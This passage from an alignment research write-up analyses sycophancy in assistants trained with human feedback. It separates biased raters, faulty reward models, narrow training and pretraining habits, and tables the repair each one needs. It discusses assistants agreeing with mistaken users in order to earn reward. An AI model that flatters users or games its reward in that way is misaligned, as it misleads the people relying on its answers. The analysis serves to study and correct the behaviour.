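The comparison suggests a way to treat sycophancy that would look like an error in the usual terms. A developer could reward disagreement slightly more than accuracy justifies, to counteract a habit of agreeing from pretraining. The reward would be outer misaligned because it would misrepresent what the developer wants, but the resulting assistant might be more accurate. An assistant can also stay honest despite a biased reward. Ngo counts only undesirable behaviour as an inner failure, which excludes this case.

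The content of the reward still matters in Turner's argument. He agrees that, other things being equal, developers should reward good behaviour and penalize bad behaviour, but he rejects the need for a reward that would be safe for a very capable system to maximize.

### The repair each case needs

If the labels are useful, knowing one should help a developer decide what to fix. The four routes call for different repairs.

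| Case | How a developer could recognize it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Biased raters | Raters choose agreeing replies to mistaken users | Different raters, access to facts, or a penalty on agreement |
| Faulty reward model | Raters choose corrections, but the reward model scores agreement higher | More comparisons in which agreement and truth conflict |
| Narrow training | Raters and reward model both favour corrections, and the assistant agrees mainly on unfamiliar kinds of prompt | More varied prompts, with mistaken users among them |
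| Early habit | The assistant already agrees too much before preference optimization | Different example replies, or later training that removes the habit |

Biased raters and a faulty reward model are both outer problems for the assistant, but collecting more comparisons from the same people helps only with the faulty reward model. If the raters prefer truth, extra comparisons about mistaken users teach the reward model to tell truth from agreement, but if they prefer agreement, it learns their bias more accurately. A developer who knew only that the problem was outer would not know whether to collect more data.

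When training is too narrow, Shah and colleagues recommend more diverse data. In one of their simulated worlds, agents collected apples while avoiding monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters and learned to go for the apples. Wei and colleagues applied much the same idea to sycophancy with their synthetic examples.

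Adding prompts with mistaken users could backfire if the raters are biased, because each one gives the assistant another chance to earn reward by agreeing. The distinction between inner and outer misalignment helps here because it separates the two causes, and mistaking one for the other could make an assistant more sycophantic.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that developers also can't anticipate every kind of prompt that matters. They also suggest keeping several models that all fit the training data and consulting a person when the models disagree. A model that had learned to follow the user and one that had learned to follow the evidence would agree whenever the user was right, but disagree about India and rice. The method could become too cautious if it required unanimity, and it fails if every model has learned to follow the user.

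Later training can repair a habit that an earlier stage caused. In Tülu 3, DPO reduced capitulation that was already present after SFT. A penalty on agreement larger than the minimal one Shapira and colleagues derived might also work. Changing the reward can therefore fix a habit that no reward caused, so a successful repair is weak evidence about the habit's origin.

*Institutional AI* (2026) argues that alignment training itself teaches models sycophancy as a proxy for the intended objective, and that sycophancy therefore needs "objective-level fixes rather than better instructions". Such fixes suit sycophancy caused by biased raters. They work less well for narrow training, where the reward is already sound and the training prompts need to change, or for habits acquired from pretraining text. Instructions can sometimes help too. A system prompt asking for truthfulness reduced capitulation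 in one of the two models that Genadi and colleagues tested.
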